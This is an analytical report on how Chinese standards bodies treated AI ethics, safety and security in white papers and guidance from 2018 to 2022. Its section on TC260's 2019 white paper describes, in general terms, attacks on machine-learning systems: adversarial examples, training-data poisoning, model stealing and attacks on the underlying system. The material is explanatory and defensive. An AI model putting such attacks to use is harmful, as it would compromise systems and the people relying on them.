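# Chinese standards bodies and guidance on AI ethics and security, 2018–2022

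## Who writes China's AI standards, and what their documents can require

A technical standard sets common terms, tests or requirements for a product or process, so that many manufacturers can build to the same description. Most countries use standards mainly to make products compatible and comparable. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a Washington research institute, contrasts this with China, where officials often treat standards as a way to upgrade the country's industry. Chinese officials also use them to explain what a general law means in practice.

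From 2018 to 2022, China's standards bodies wrote white papers on artificial intelligence, a national plan for AI standards, and a short guide on the harm that AI may do to people and society. None of these texts bound AI developers by itself. How much weight a company had to give them depended on who backed them and on how a voluntary text can become an obligation in China.

### The mandate of 2017

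The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the text in English that August as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan is best known for its aim of Chinese leadership in a range of AI fields by 2030, but it also refers to standards throughout. In *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) found that the plan uses the Chinese word for "standards" 24 times, nearly as often as the word for "policy".

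One clause in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) deals directly with standards. Under it, the government is to "gradually establish and improve" technical standards for AI's common foundations, interoperability and industrial applications, and for cybersecurity and privacy protection. Industry associations are to work faster on standards for self-driving cars and service robots. The clause does not mention ethics.

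The State Council's plan has a separate heading for ethics. TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) summarizes the plan as calling for laws, regulations and ethical norms for AI. This meant research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing accountability, ethical assessment at several levels, and codes of conduct for AI product designers. Another passage called for a system to supervise and assess AI security, with research on AI's effects on national security, early-warning mechanisms, and continuing evaluation of AI research and applications.

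The standards bodies had a clear mandate on cybersecurity and privacy and a much looser one on ethics, but they took up ethics anyway. An expert committee under the science ministry published general principles (the Governance Principles of 2019 and the Ethical Norms of 2021), while the standards bodies worked on documents closer to a developer's daily work.

### The bodies

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the ministry-level State Administration for Market Regulation, heads China's standards system. NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* dates the law's revision to November 2017 and the revised version's entry into force to 1 January 2018. The law makes the State Council's standardization department, in practice SAC, responsible for recommended national standards. Ministries organise the drafting of mandatory standards, while SAC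 approves the projects and assigns the numbers. Technical committees of companies, researchers and other interested parties do most of the detailed drafting and review.

TC28, the national committee for information technology, handles AI as a technology. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) dates the committee's AI subcommittee to March 2020 and gives it a wide remit, from basic technology to risk management, trustworthiness, governance and applications. It has grown a lot since: SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025) counts 27 working groups, 12 of them formed in 2024. (SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a project that European institutions finance to follow Chinese standards.)

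TC260 is the committee for information security, now renamed the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. Its tie to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, sets it apart. SESEC (2024) describes TC260 as working under the leadership of the CAC, SAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy head of the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place the committee under the CAC, which they call the country's most powerful regulator in this area. These accounts describe TC260 in 2024 and 2025, so they are weaker evidence for its position in 2019 or 2021.

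TC260 and TC28 are easy to confuse, even for specialists. China Policy's *new AI standards committee emphasises global collaboration* places the AI subcommittee under TC260, but CESI, which runs the subcommittee's secretariat, places it under TC28.

CESI, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, is a think tank under MIIT. It does much of the work on national standards, drafting texts, running secretariats and gathering contributors, but does not issue them. Ding and colleagues call it the main player in standards for information and communications technology. It is involved in both committees. CESI is listed first among the 29 institutions behind TC260's 2019 white paper, and it published the paper on its own website.

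In January 2018 SAC added a coordinating body, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Working Group, along with a group of expert advisers. CESI leads the design of the overall AI standards system and says it relies on the General Working Group to bring in companies, universities and users.

Companies take a large part in drafting these documents. More than 30 organisations contributed to CESI's first AI white paper, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. Ding and colleagues observe that most of the drafters came from the private sector, and that there was no counterpart to the civil society groups, such as the AI Now Institute, that were leading similar discussions in the United States. This seems relevant to any requirements the documents place on developers, since developers helped write them.

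### China and the international committee

SC 42 is the international subcommittee for AI standards. It was created in October 2017 by JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). China's counterpart to JTC 1 is TC28. Its AI subcommittee is also numbered 42, so Chinese and European documents write its name out as SAC/TC28/SC42. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes the Chinese subcommittee as a mirror of the international one.

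China was prominent in SC 42 from the start. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, where a large delegation led by CESI's vice president, Sun Wenlong, presented the institute's new white paper. People familiar with the process told Ding and colleagues that the contest for the secretariat had been fierce. The American National Standards Institute won it, and Ding and colleagues describe it as a consolation of sorts for China that Beijing hosted the first meeting and Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, became chairman. A CESI official also became convener of one of the first study groups.

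Ding and colleagues thought this early role, and a scope that might include algorithmic bias and other social questions, could let Chinese participants influence ethical norms well beyond China. Chinese accounts of the Beijing meeting referred to the country's "right to speak" in international bodies. By 2021 CESI was also reporting SC 42's work on trustworthiness, bias and ethical concerns back to Chinese readers. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* lists an international specification on the controllability of automated AI systems among the projects of a CESI-led group in TC28's subcommittee.

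### Four kinds of document, from strongest to weakest

Mandatory national standards carry the code GB, and the law reserves them for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, and national security. Under Article 25, in SESEC's English version of the law, *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails to comply. One example is GB 46864-2025, on wiping information from electronic products, listed in SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026). AI seems to have had no mandatory standard from 2018 to 2022. In December 2024, SESEC still described TC260 as working on China's first mandatory AI standard, on labels for AI-generated content.

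The next tier is the recommended national standard, GB/T, whose use the state only "encourages". One example is GB/T 46903-2025, which covers audits of how companies protect personal information. Standards for a single industry or locality are also recommended. Associations and companies may write their own standards; the China Electronics Standardization Association issued one on evaluating deep learning algorithms in 2018. The US-China Business Council's *Standards Setting in China* (2020) reports that companies often put their effort into the mandatory standards that could affect their profits.

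Practice guides, which are short technical documents from TC260, are weaker still. The most important one here is the January 2021 guide on preventing AI ethical security risks (TC260-PG-20211A). Article 2 of the Standardization Law lists national, industry, local, social organization and enterprise standards, but not practice guides, so the 2021 guide is not a standard under that law.

White papers, which are research and planning documents, rank lowest. CESI (2018) describes its first AI white paper as an "initial link" between the technology, the industry and standardization, and expects to keep revising it. Neither a white paper nor a practice guide creates a legal duty, but the guide ranks higher because it gives instructions to people who build and use AI, while a white paper is mostly for planning what the standards community should write next.

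### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Calling Chinese standards "voluntary" is a little misleading. Ding and colleagues argue that standards with a domestic policy purpose act more like regulation, because they contain requirements "that companies can be audited against" even when they have no formal force.

Recommended (GB/T) standards get some of their force from the Standardization Law. A company may be free to ignore them, but Article 27 requires it to disclose which standards it follows, including recommended ones, and its products and services must then meet those standards. If they do not, Article 36 makes the company liable under civil law.

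A law or regulator can also rely on a standard. Chinese law on personal information requires compliance audits, and TC260 wrote its audit standard to help carry out that requirement. A company facing an audit therefore has reason to follow the standard, even if it is voluntary. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes such standards as generally not mandatory but a good reference point for companies trying to comply with the law.

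Certification works in a similar way. GB/T 46068-2025, which Chambers also lists, sets the security requirements a company must meet if it wants to be certified for processing personal information across borders.

Procurement can also make a standard binding, because a supplier has to meet any standard that a buyer writes into the contract. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) classes requirements that buyers impose through the supply chain as a tool of "soft law", and notes that regulators can cite standards to set more specific requirements. The paper is about AI governance in general and offers no evidence on Chinese tenders.

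Finally, a non-binding text can lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer describe how TC260 released a non-binding framework on AI safety in September 2024 and, four months later, published a draft map of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the next nine months. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does.

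The white papers of 2018–2022 could shape later standards but gave an auditor little to check. The demands in the 2021 practice guide are addressed to developers and others who handle AI, and a regulator or customer could have asked them to comply. But the duty to honour a declared standard would not obviously cover the guide, because a practice guide is not one of the law's types of standard. For the duty to apply, a company would have had to write the guide's demands into a standard of its own.

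### "Safety" or "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety, security, or both at once. English speakers in the AI field usually distinguish the two. Safety concerns harm from accidents and from a system's own failings, while security concerns protection against attackers. Anyone translating these documents into English therefore has to choose between the two words.

In a note to the English translation of TC260's 2019 white paper by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2019), the translator explains that "security" seemed a better choice than "safety" through most of the paper, and that debatable cases "default" to it. The rule is sensible, but it means that "security" in the English text doesn't always reflect a judgement that the Chinese meant security rather than safety. The title could also have been translated as "AI Safety Standardization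 White Paper".

Other translations switch between "safety" and "security". CSET's version of the 2018 white paper has a section on "AI safety issues" and a later one on "Security/ethics standards". Part H of the national plan for AI standards is "security and ethics" in CSET's English version of the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). In the translation of CESI's 2021 white paper, the same part is "Safety and ethics" in the text and "Security and ethics" in the diagram.

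Searching the English versions for "AI safety" is therefore a poor way to find out whether Chinese standards bodies cared about it, because the results depend on the translators' habits as well as the bodies' concerns. It is better to look at the harm each passage discusses and ask whether it comes from an attacker, a careless user or the system itself.

### The documents in order of date

- January 2018: CESI's first *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*.
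- 2019: the General Working Group's report on the ethical risks of AI.
- October 2019: TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*.
- July 2020: the national guidelines for a system of AI standards, from SAC and four other agencies, online that August.
- January 2021: TC260's practice guide on preventing AI ethical security risks.
- July 2021: the new edition of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*.

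## The 2018 AI Standardization White Paper and the 2019 ethical risk report

CESI published its first *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* online on 24 January 2018. Most of it surveys the AI industry and plans technical standards for areas such as speech recognition, chips and smart speakers. Only about three of the main text's sixty pages deal directly with safety, ethics and privacy. They describe fairly clearly what might go wrong with AI, but the paper's list of standards covers very little of this.

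### Who wrote the white paper, and why

The Chinese original, *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (中国电子技术标准化研究院 [CESI], 2018), lists 30 contributors. Twenty-one are companies, including SenseTime and CloudWalk, which sell facial recognition. The others are five universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a software centre in Shanghai and CESI itself. MIIT's science and technology department and a department of SAC guided the work.

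The 2018 AI Standardization White Paper was meant to survey the field, design a system of standards for it and identify the ones China needed soonest. The work was urgent because AI standardization had barely begun anywhere. China was "basically on the same starting line" as the rest of the world, as CESI put it, and could take the lead if it moved fast. The paper was also meant to contain few statements of opinion, but its section on safety, ethics and privacy consists almost entirely of opinions about what governments and companies ought to do.

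That section starts from the premise that the public will accept AI only if people believe it does far more good than harm, so the drafters treat safety, ethics and privacy largely as conditions for the industry's growth. Ding and colleagues see the same motive behind China's work on AI standards generally. A standard test for service robots or facial recognition, for example, might prevent the kind of widely reported accident that turns people against a technology.

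### Safety: why the usual controls might fail

The argument about safety begins with autonomy. Once switched on, an AI system can act on what it knows and correct itself without further instructions. Its decisions may therefore have unexpected consequences, and even its designers and manufacturers may be unable to foresee its risks.

The White Paper then compares AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear programme needs a large infrastructure, which presumably gives a government something to watch and license. AI needs only computers and the internet, so anyone with the right skills can build a dangerous product anywhere, at any time. Outsiders cannot follow how the program runs, and it is hard to control how far or how fast it spreads. The White Paper concludes that traditional methods of control will not work, so "regulators must consider deeper ethical issues", in DigiChina's translation,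 and make sure that AI meets ethical requirements.

This last step seems weak. If the authorities cannot find the people who build a dangerous system, they will also have trouble holding those people to ethical requirements. The claim about infrastructure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the white paper, in which the "infrastructure provider", who supplies chips, sensors and cloud computing, is one of the four main roles in any AI system. The drafters may have meant only that a finished program is cheap to copy and run. That would be reasonable, but regulators could still reach the makers of large systems.

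The White Paper then says that because an AI system's behavior depends on how people set it up, its design goals must match the interests and ethics of most humans. A system with such goals should make "relatively safe decisions" even when its surroundings change. This is close to what AI researchers call alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims people actually want. CESI offers no way to check whether a system meets the requirement, and the phrase "most humans" leaves open what should happen when people disagree. An earlier chapter adds that AI should ideally serve people and should not harm them, especially not on purpose.

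The white paper's safety concerns apply to any system that acts without supervision, so they do not depend on human-level AI, which the paper treats as remote. It cites American experts who expected "strong AI", meaning machines that really think and are aware of themselves, to be at least decades away. It also reports that most brain scientists thought it would take centuries or longer to explain how the brain produces intelligence, if anyone ever managed it. The paper does suggest that engineers might copy the brain's structure in hardware without first understanding it, which could be feasible within decades, but it does not connect this possibility with its safety section.

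The remedies are mostly legal. Lawmakers should spell out the rights and duties of developers, manufacturers, service providers and end users, so that someone is accountable when AI causes harm. Because these parties may be in countries with no common agreement on AI, China should also promote universal rules and standards.

### Ethics: human interests and liability

CESI sets out two ethical principles. Under the principle of human interests, the ultimate goal of AI should be to benefit people. AI should respect human rights, benefit people and the natural environment as much as possible, and reduce the risks from technology. CESI also says governments should teach people about AI ethics and safety and alert society to the abuse of AI.

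The document illustrates the principle with a university that uses machine learning to assess applicants and trains the system on its past decisions. If admissions staff used to discriminate by sex, deliberately or not, the data will reflect that. The system may then make the bias worse as it repeats its calculations, and the bias could become permanent unless somebody corrects it. The harm comes from the data and the way the system learns, so it can occur without an attacker and even when the university uses the system as its makers intended.

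The principle of liability (*zeren*, which also means "responsibility") concerns who answers for AI. It has two sub-principles, one under which others should be able to hold developers accountable for the technology they build, and another under which companies that use AI should face a reasonable system of liability and compensation.

The 2018 AI Standardization White Paper says that developers should follow a principle of transparency. People should know how and why an AI system makes a particular decision, such as why a neural network produced a certain output. Otherwise they cannot work out who is liable for the decision. They should also know where the data came from, since even a dataset with no obvious faults may contain hidden prejudice. The white paper also warns, without elaborating, about the dangers of several AI systems working together.

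Companies that apply AI should follow a principle of matching rights and responsibilities. They should keep proper records of necessary business data and accept supervision of their algorithms and reasonable review of their commercial applications. In return, they may protect their "core parameters" as intellectual property or trade secrets.

These two demands could easily conflict. If "core parameters" means the numbers inside a model that determine its output, an inspector without access to them could do little more than test the system from outside, which may not explain why it reached a decision. The white paper has no rule for resolving such conflicts. It concedes that AI companies had not yet balanced secrecy against transparency, and that engineers tended to ignore ethics when they developed products. The allowance for trade secrets is not very surprising, since 21 of the 30 contributors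 were companies.

English accounts disagree about how many principles there are. Ding and colleagues count four. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, lists three and leaves out transparency. The Chinese text numbers only two, and puts both transparency and matching rights and responsibilities under liability. This affects the purpose of transparency, which in the Chinese version is mainly to help establish who is to blame. A company could therefore argue that it owes people an explanation only when something has gone wrong.

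### Privacy: beyond consent

The 2018 white paper is most specific about privacy. It says existing rules depended on whether a person had explicitly agreed to the collection of personal information. AI makes that agreement much less useful because it can infer things the person never agreed to disclose. A company might work out private facts from public data, or use one person's records to learn about friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to anything.

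The white paper therefore calls for rules on collecting and using data that apply regardless of what a person has consented to, standard procedures that developers can follow to protect privacy, and rules for inferences that go beyond the original consent. More speculatively, it suggests that software agents could manage people's data for them, granting different permissions in different situations. The idea resembles a project on personal data agents at the IEEE, an international association of engineers, which the white paper lists elsewhere.

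The AI Standardization White Paper also says that AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use personal data. This can improve public services, but the paper warns that departments and individual officials may use the data improperly. Ding and colleagues call the paper's discussion of data privacy "thoughtful and at times frank", which seems fair, but none of the proposed remedies specifically targets the government.

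Elsewhere the White Paper is much more enthusiastic about official uses of data. Its preface welcomes AI that can, in CESI's English version, "promptly grasp changes in collective consciousness and psychology" and so help the authorities govern society. In an appendix of model applications, Alibaba describes its "city brain", which pools data from companies, the police, other government bodies and telecoms operators. Alibaba promises to keep the data secure but does not mention consent. In another entry, Baidu describes a system that collects, translates and analyses texts in Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian, as well as foreign languages. Its users include a Chinese military research institute.

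Three years later, MERICS found a similar imbalance in China's emerging data protection rules, which limited companies but left the government with almost unrestrained power to collect and use data for public security and law enforcement.

### What reached the standards plan

CESI divided its system of AI standards into six parts (the national guidelines of 2020 have eight). An appendix lists 200 standards that were in force, in preparation or planned, and a shorter table lists the ones that China needed urgently.

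| Part | Main subjects | All standards | Urgent standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Foundations | Terms, reference architecture, data, testing | 12 | 3 |
| B. Platforms and support | Big data, cloud computing, sensors, chips | 33 | 6 |
| C. Key technologies | Machine learning, vision, speech, biometrics, virtual reality | 67 | 17 |
| D. Products and services | Robots, vehicles, smart devices | 23 | 1 |
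| E. Applications | Homes, factories, cities, transport, health care, finance | 55 | 3 |
| F. Security/ethics | Security, ethics, privacy | 10 | 1 |
| Total | | 200 | 31 |

Ding and colleagues give the number of urgent standards as 23, but CESI's own table has 31.

In the diagram of the system, part F runs alongside all the others, which suggests that security and ethics should apply at every level. But the White Paper's summary of the system mentions only that part F provides security standards, and the list of 200 shortens the label "security/ethics" to "security".

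The ten standards under that label mostly cover conventional information security. Six deal with the internet of things (networks of connected devices), two with cloud computing, and one with using biometrics to verify identity. Only the tenth has AI in its title. It was to set technical requirements for "security situational awareness", which usually means monitoring networks for threats, so it may well have been about using AI to defend networks rather than protecting people from AI. No title in the whole list mentions ethics.

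Ten out of 200 slightly undercounts the safety work, because seven standards elsewhere in the list also have *anquan* in their titles. They cover subjects such as industrial robots, educational robots and mobile phone operating systems. Two of the seven carry the mandatory code GB, though neither title mentions AI. One of these two, oddly for a list of AI standards, sets safety requirements for industrial trucks but expressly excludes driverless ones.

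The list of urgent standards gives a better idea of the drafters' priorities. Eight of the 31 standards, including a guide to evaluating smart speakers, deal with voice interaction. The only entry under security is again the standard on situational awareness.

In its notes on part F (section 5.2.6), the 2018 AI Standardization White Paper calls for research into AI's security risks, ethical design and security assessment, and for requirements and test methods for algorithms, products and whole systems. It acknowledges that few existing standards dealt with the security of AI itself, and that most covered particular applications, such as self-driving cars, or supporting matters, such as the security of big data. For the next stage, it suggests work on subjects such as public safety systems in smart cities and the misuse of data in finance.

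The 2018 white paper also predicted that standards on ethics and safety would lag behind the technology, and that this would cause more disputes. It reports that the IEEE had already approved seven standards projects in this area, on subjects such as ethical problems in system design, the transparency of autonomous systems and algorithmic bias. Some of the lag was therefore the drafters' choice, since they knew what an ethics standard might look like but did not include one in their own list, even as a plan.

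### A "threat to humans"

The 2018 White Paper lists eight needs that AI standards should meet before it sets out the standards system. The seventh (section 4.5.7) is to ensure safety and ethics. The first problem described in that section is that AI systems gather large amounts of personal and biometric information, and their designers may not have built in suitable privacy protection from the beginning.

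The passage then turns to physical danger. CESI warns that AI systems "may pose a threat to humans" (可能会对人类构成威胁) if they have "a direct impact on human safety and the safety of life". It calls for rules and assessments, through standards and other means, to make such systems safe before they come into wide use.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, read this in its *State of AI Safety in China* (October 2023) as a sign that the drafters took a broad view of the threat. That reading has some support. The wording does not limit the cause of the danger, so it could cover a system that fails by itself as well as one that people misuse. The word for "humans", *renlei* (人类), often means humankind as a whole, so "a threat to humanity" is a possible translation. The passage also fits the earlier worries about unforeseen decisions and badly chosen goals.

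However, *renlei* is also the ordinary word for human beings as opposed to machines, and the paper uses it that way throughout. The examples around the passage are fairly modest. Two items earlier, the same list names self-driving systems and service robots as the products that need assessment. The paper's discussion of user safety mentions the "trolley problem" (whom a self-driving car should hit if it cannot avoid everyone) and leaks of fingerprint data from Apple phones. The paper does not describe any way AI could endanger humankind as a whole, and it puts human-level AI decades away at the earliest.

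A narrower reading therefore seems more likely. The passage probably refers to machines that can injure or kill the people around them, and perhaps to software in hospitals or public infrastructure. Concordia AI's reading is possible, but the passage is too short and general to be strong evidence on its own.

The AI Standardization White Paper of January 2018 already called for dangerous AI systems to be assessed before they came into wide use, without waiting for accidents. But none of the 200 standards would clearly do this. They include a planned guide to evaluating AI, but it was apparently meant to grade how intelligent a system is.

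### A voice in international rules

Ding and colleagues argue that the white paper also had a diplomatic purpose. Chinese representatives had long felt excluded when others made the rules for the global internet, and the government did not want to repeat the experience with AI. The "right to speak" was meant to bring economic benefits and prestige. Influence in SC 42 was valuable because the subcommittee belongs to a system that produces 85 per cent of international product standards. Ding and colleagues worried that if China succeeded, government-led technical bodies might gain influence at the expense of independent groups in North America and Europe.

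The 2018 AI Standardization White Paper calls for universal rules on AI safety. Its closing recommendations include bringing Chinese companies and researchers into international standards work to raise the country's "right to speak". MERICS also sees in the paper a wish to use technical standards as a tool of AI governance at home and abroad.

There is less evidence that the drafters had a distinctive set of ethical norms to export. Their two principles are general enough that many people outside China could accept them. The Chinese proposals that Ding and colleagues mention from the first SC 42 meeting in Beijing were technical, covering ways to represent neural networks, compress models and organise knowledge as linked facts.

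China was also still some way from leading. Twenty of the 200 standards on the list have an international standard beside them, in a column that shows which international standard the Chinese one adopts and whether the Chinese version is identical or modified. For example, a 2010 Chinese standard on biometric data formats is a modified version of a 2006 ISO/IEC standard. In these cases China was adopting rules that an international committee had already written. Ding and colleagues report instead that ISO and IEC were in the process of adopting the 20 Chinese standards, nearly all of them on biometrics, which looks like a misreading of the column.

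CESI does report that the international committee took on one Chinese proposal as a project. A Chinese committee put it forward in 2017 as a framework for user interfaces in affective computing, which deals with machines that recognise or express emotions. China was starting to write international standards, but not yet on ethics.

### The General Working Group's report of 2019

CESI also runs the secretariat of the General Working Group. The group was to coordinate AI standards, run trials of national standards and organise China's part in international work. It could also set up smaller groups for particular subjects. CESI's list of the group's duties does not include ethics.

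The group nevertheless published its *Artificial Intelligence Ethical Risk Analysis Report* (人工智能伦理风险分析报告) in April 2019. MERICS (2021) lists the report in a timeline of Chinese documents on AI ethics and governance, alongside Baidu's four ethical principles and TC260's October 2019 white paper. The entry gives only the title and the group's name, so it does not show how the group classified the risks, whether it had a method for assessing them, or whether it kept CESI's two principles.

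The report's subject follows from the white paper, which named both security risks and ethical design as research topics. There also seems to be some continuity between the two documents, since CESI compiled the white paper and ran the secretariat of the group behind the report.

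## TC260's 2019 AI Security Standardization White Paper

TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* examines AI much as a security engineer would examine a company's network, identifying what needs protection, where it is weak, and who or what might exploit the weakness. Its chapter on risk alone runs to ten pages in CSET's English translation, whereas CESI had given safety, ethics and privacy about three pages in 2018.

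The method suits attacks on AI systems, and TC260 managed to extend it to bias and privacy. It is less suited to systems that cause harm without being attacked or misused.

The paper is dated October 2019, and CESI posted it online on 1 November. SESEC (2020) gives the official release date as 27 December, during a week of TC260 working group meetings. The committee's special working group on big data security drafted the paper. Twenty-one of the 29 contributing institutions were companies, including AI developers such as Baidu and the facial recognition firm Yitu, as well as cybersecurity firms such as 360, Topsec and NSFOCUS. Much of the content came from a research project that TC260 set up in 2018, China's first national project on AI security standards. The same working group later built on the paper in a new edition, TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023).

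### Threats, weaknesses and assets

TC260 defines AI security risk as the possibility that a threat exploits a vulnerability in an AI asset and so causes a security incident or affects the parties involved. The assets are data, algorithm models, infrastructure (such as software frameworks, chips and sensors), products and services, and whole industry applications. For example, if a vandal alters a road sign and a self-driving car misreads it, the vandal is the threat, the car's image recognition model is the asset, and the model's sensitivity to small changes is the vulnerability.

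This is standard practice in information security. It also matches ISO/IEC TR 24028, an international report on trustworthy AI that SC 42 was still drafting when TC260 wrote its paper. ISO and IEC published the report in 2020, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report uses the general information security definition of a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or control that one or more threats can exploit.

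The definition works less well when the harm comes from the system's own design. If a recruitment system rejects women because of its training data, nobody has attacked it, and its owner may consider every asset intact. TC260 covers such cases by listing these problems as "hidden dangers" of the assets, whether or not any threat exploits them.

### Four kinds of attack

AI systems face the same attacks as other computer systems, such as floods of traffic that disable a server. TC260 lists four more that particularly affect machine learning systems.

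An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too subtly for people to notice, so that a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The alteration can be physical, as in research TC260 cites in which slight changes to a road sign made a detection system mistake it for a speed limit sign. (CSET's translation calls the original a "parking sign", which probably means a stop sign.) Attackers can also use adversarial examples to impersonate someone in a face or voice recognition system, or to get spam and malicious files past a filter.

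In data poisoning, the attacker inserts abnormal data into the training set. This requires access to that data, so the most exposed systems are those that learn continuously from online data or need regular retraining, such as recommendation systems and spam filters. Developers can reduce the risk by filtering the data properly.

Attackers often begin stealing a model by sending it many queries. They use the answers to train a similar model or to infer the original's parameters and training data. If the model is stored on a user's phone, they can extract its files by ordinary reverse engineering.

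Attacks on the underlying system target the software and hardware that the model runs on. An attacker might hijack the program's control flow so that it skips the model's calculations or trains the model wrongly. They could also use fake devices, because machine learning systems often reach their specialised chips through a simulation layer.

TC260 relates these attacks to the three classic aims of information security. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot access the data or the model, integrity means that nobody has tampered with them, and availability means that people can use them when needed.

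| Attack | Stage of the model's life | What it mainly harms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Training, testing and use | Integrity and availability of the model |
| Data poisoning | Mainly training | Integrity of the data, availability of the model |
| Model stealing | Use | Confidentiality of the data and the model, privacy |
| Attacks on the underlying system | Not specified | Confidentiality of data, integrity of data and calculations, sometimes availability |

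For adversarial examples, CSET's English has "usability" instead of "availability", but the Chinese term is probably the same.

The list is very close to the one in the international report, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the same three examples of attacks on devices. That text presents them as future threats, whereas TC260 describes them as attacks that systems may face now. TC260 cites the international draft by number elsewhere, so it probably took much of the list from that draft.

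### Dangers that need no attacker

TC260 sorts the hidden dangers into five groups: algorithm models, data and privacy, infrastructure, applications, and abuse.

TC260 cites research showing that more accurate algorithm models are generally less resistant to adversarial examples, so improving one quality may weaken the other. Training data also cannot cover every situation. Ordinary changes in light, angle or contrast can affect an image model's output unpredictably, and in a self-driving car such errors take effect immediately.

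Bias also belongs to this group. As in CESI's example of university admissions, it can come from the training data and get worse as the system learns. TC260 says it can also come from the designer's views, and that discrimination could seriously harm people in other settings such as crime assessment, lending and hiring.

The last problem with models is the "black box". Deep learning systems have millions or even billions of parameters, and their developers struggle to explain what these do. In finance, health care and transport, people's trust in a system may depend on whether they can understand it.

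The white paper's section on data and privacy is its most practical. Developers need large and varied datasets, which makes it hard to collect only what is necessary. They may take data that was made public for research and use it commercially, beyond what people agreed to. People may find it difficult to withdraw their consent later, because the developer has already trained the model on their data. Merging an anonymous dataset with others can reveal who is in it. Outside workers hired to label data can see the originals and could steal or contaminate them.

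The section gives two examples. In August 2019, Swedish regulators fined a school 200,000 kronor for recording attendance with facial recognition. That February, news broke that the Chinese company SenseNets had leaked facial recognition data on more than 2.5 million people, mainly because a database had no password.

These are all failures by companies, schools and their contractors. In 2018 CESI had warned that government departments and individual officials might misuse personal data. TC260's discussion of data and privacy is several times longer than CESI's but has no such warning.

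The white paper lists six dangers under infrastructure. Three are open-source developers who overlook security, flaws in common machine learning software such as TensorFlow and Caffe, and the usual faults of computers and programs. The other three, which are not obviously about infrastructure, are the complexity of AI systems, the difficulty of predicting their behaviour, and the different ways people react to them.

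Applications inherit all the weaknesses of the models, data and infrastructure beneath them, and add their own. A self-driving car has more connections to outside systems, and each is a possible way in for an attacker. An attacker who gets hold of a smart speaker can take it apart and plant a back door in a memory chip, then listen in or steal personal data.

### What counts as abuse

In TC260's account, the fifth group, abuse, covers both the improper or malicious use of AI to cause security threats and the use of AI in ways that cause "uncontrollable security risks".

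Most of TC260's examples of malicious use are crimes. Attackers can use AI to automate network attacks that used to require many skilled people. Criminals can use it to target harmful information at particular audiences and make that information harder to detect. In 2017, fraudsters in Zhejiang, Hubei and elsewhere used synthetic speech to pose as their victims' relatives. In 2018, a team at Northwest University showed that AI could solve the verification codes on login pages in 0.05 seconds after training on only 500 of the target codes.

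To explain the other meaning, TC260 turns to the international draft, which it says divides abuse into three levels:

- Misuse is excessive dependence on AI that leads to unforeseen bad results.
- Disuse is too little dependence on AI, which also leads to bad results.
- Abuse, in the narrow sense, is building an AI system without enough respect for the interests of its end users.

The terms "misuse", "disuse" and "abuse" fit the heading badly. In the published report, they describe how people and automated systems work together, and none of them requires bad intentions. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives examples of each. Misuse is a driver no longer watching the road, and disuse is a driver causing an accident by overriding a system that was working correctly. Abuse is a design that makes the automation hard to override. The report covers malicious use elsewhere, in passages on password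 guessing and on machines that impersonate people.

TC260 therefore puts careless drivers, negligent manufacturers and fraudsters in one category, although they need different remedies. Better warnings and training might help a driver who trusts the car too much, but would not stop someone from faking a relative's voice. TC260 lists the three terms but makes little use of them, and returns to swapped faces, forged handwriting, imitated voices and chat robots.

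### Three wider impacts

TC260 names five areas that a serious incident could affect. It discusses national security, social ethics and personal safety, but only names cybersecurity and personal privacy.

On national security, TC260 describes AI weapons that recognise and strike targets automatically, fake images for use as camouflage and decoys, and machine learning for electronic warfare. It calls these a threat to national defence but notes that they speed up combat and make armed forces more capable. It also says that someone could use AI to influence public opinion by working out people's political leanings from their behaviour, sending each group the content it wants to see, and imitating real people's speech. TC260 is also concerned that AI could help intelligence services extract state secrets from large amounts of data.

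TC260's concerns about social ethics include unemployment among less skilled workers and, in the long run, greater inequality. Companion robots might also be so considerate and obedient that their owners feel less need for other people. TC260 asks who should be liable for a wrong diagnosis or a crash, and whether the law should give AI some rights. It leaves both questions to the authorities, researchers and industry.

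TC260 discusses risks to personal safety from defective or hacked medical devices and cars, and from autonomous weapons. It mentions "killer bees" (杀人蜂), weapons that use facial recognition and automatic control to find and attack their targets. It calls weapons that may choose and kill human beings a "grave threat" to people's safety and freedom.

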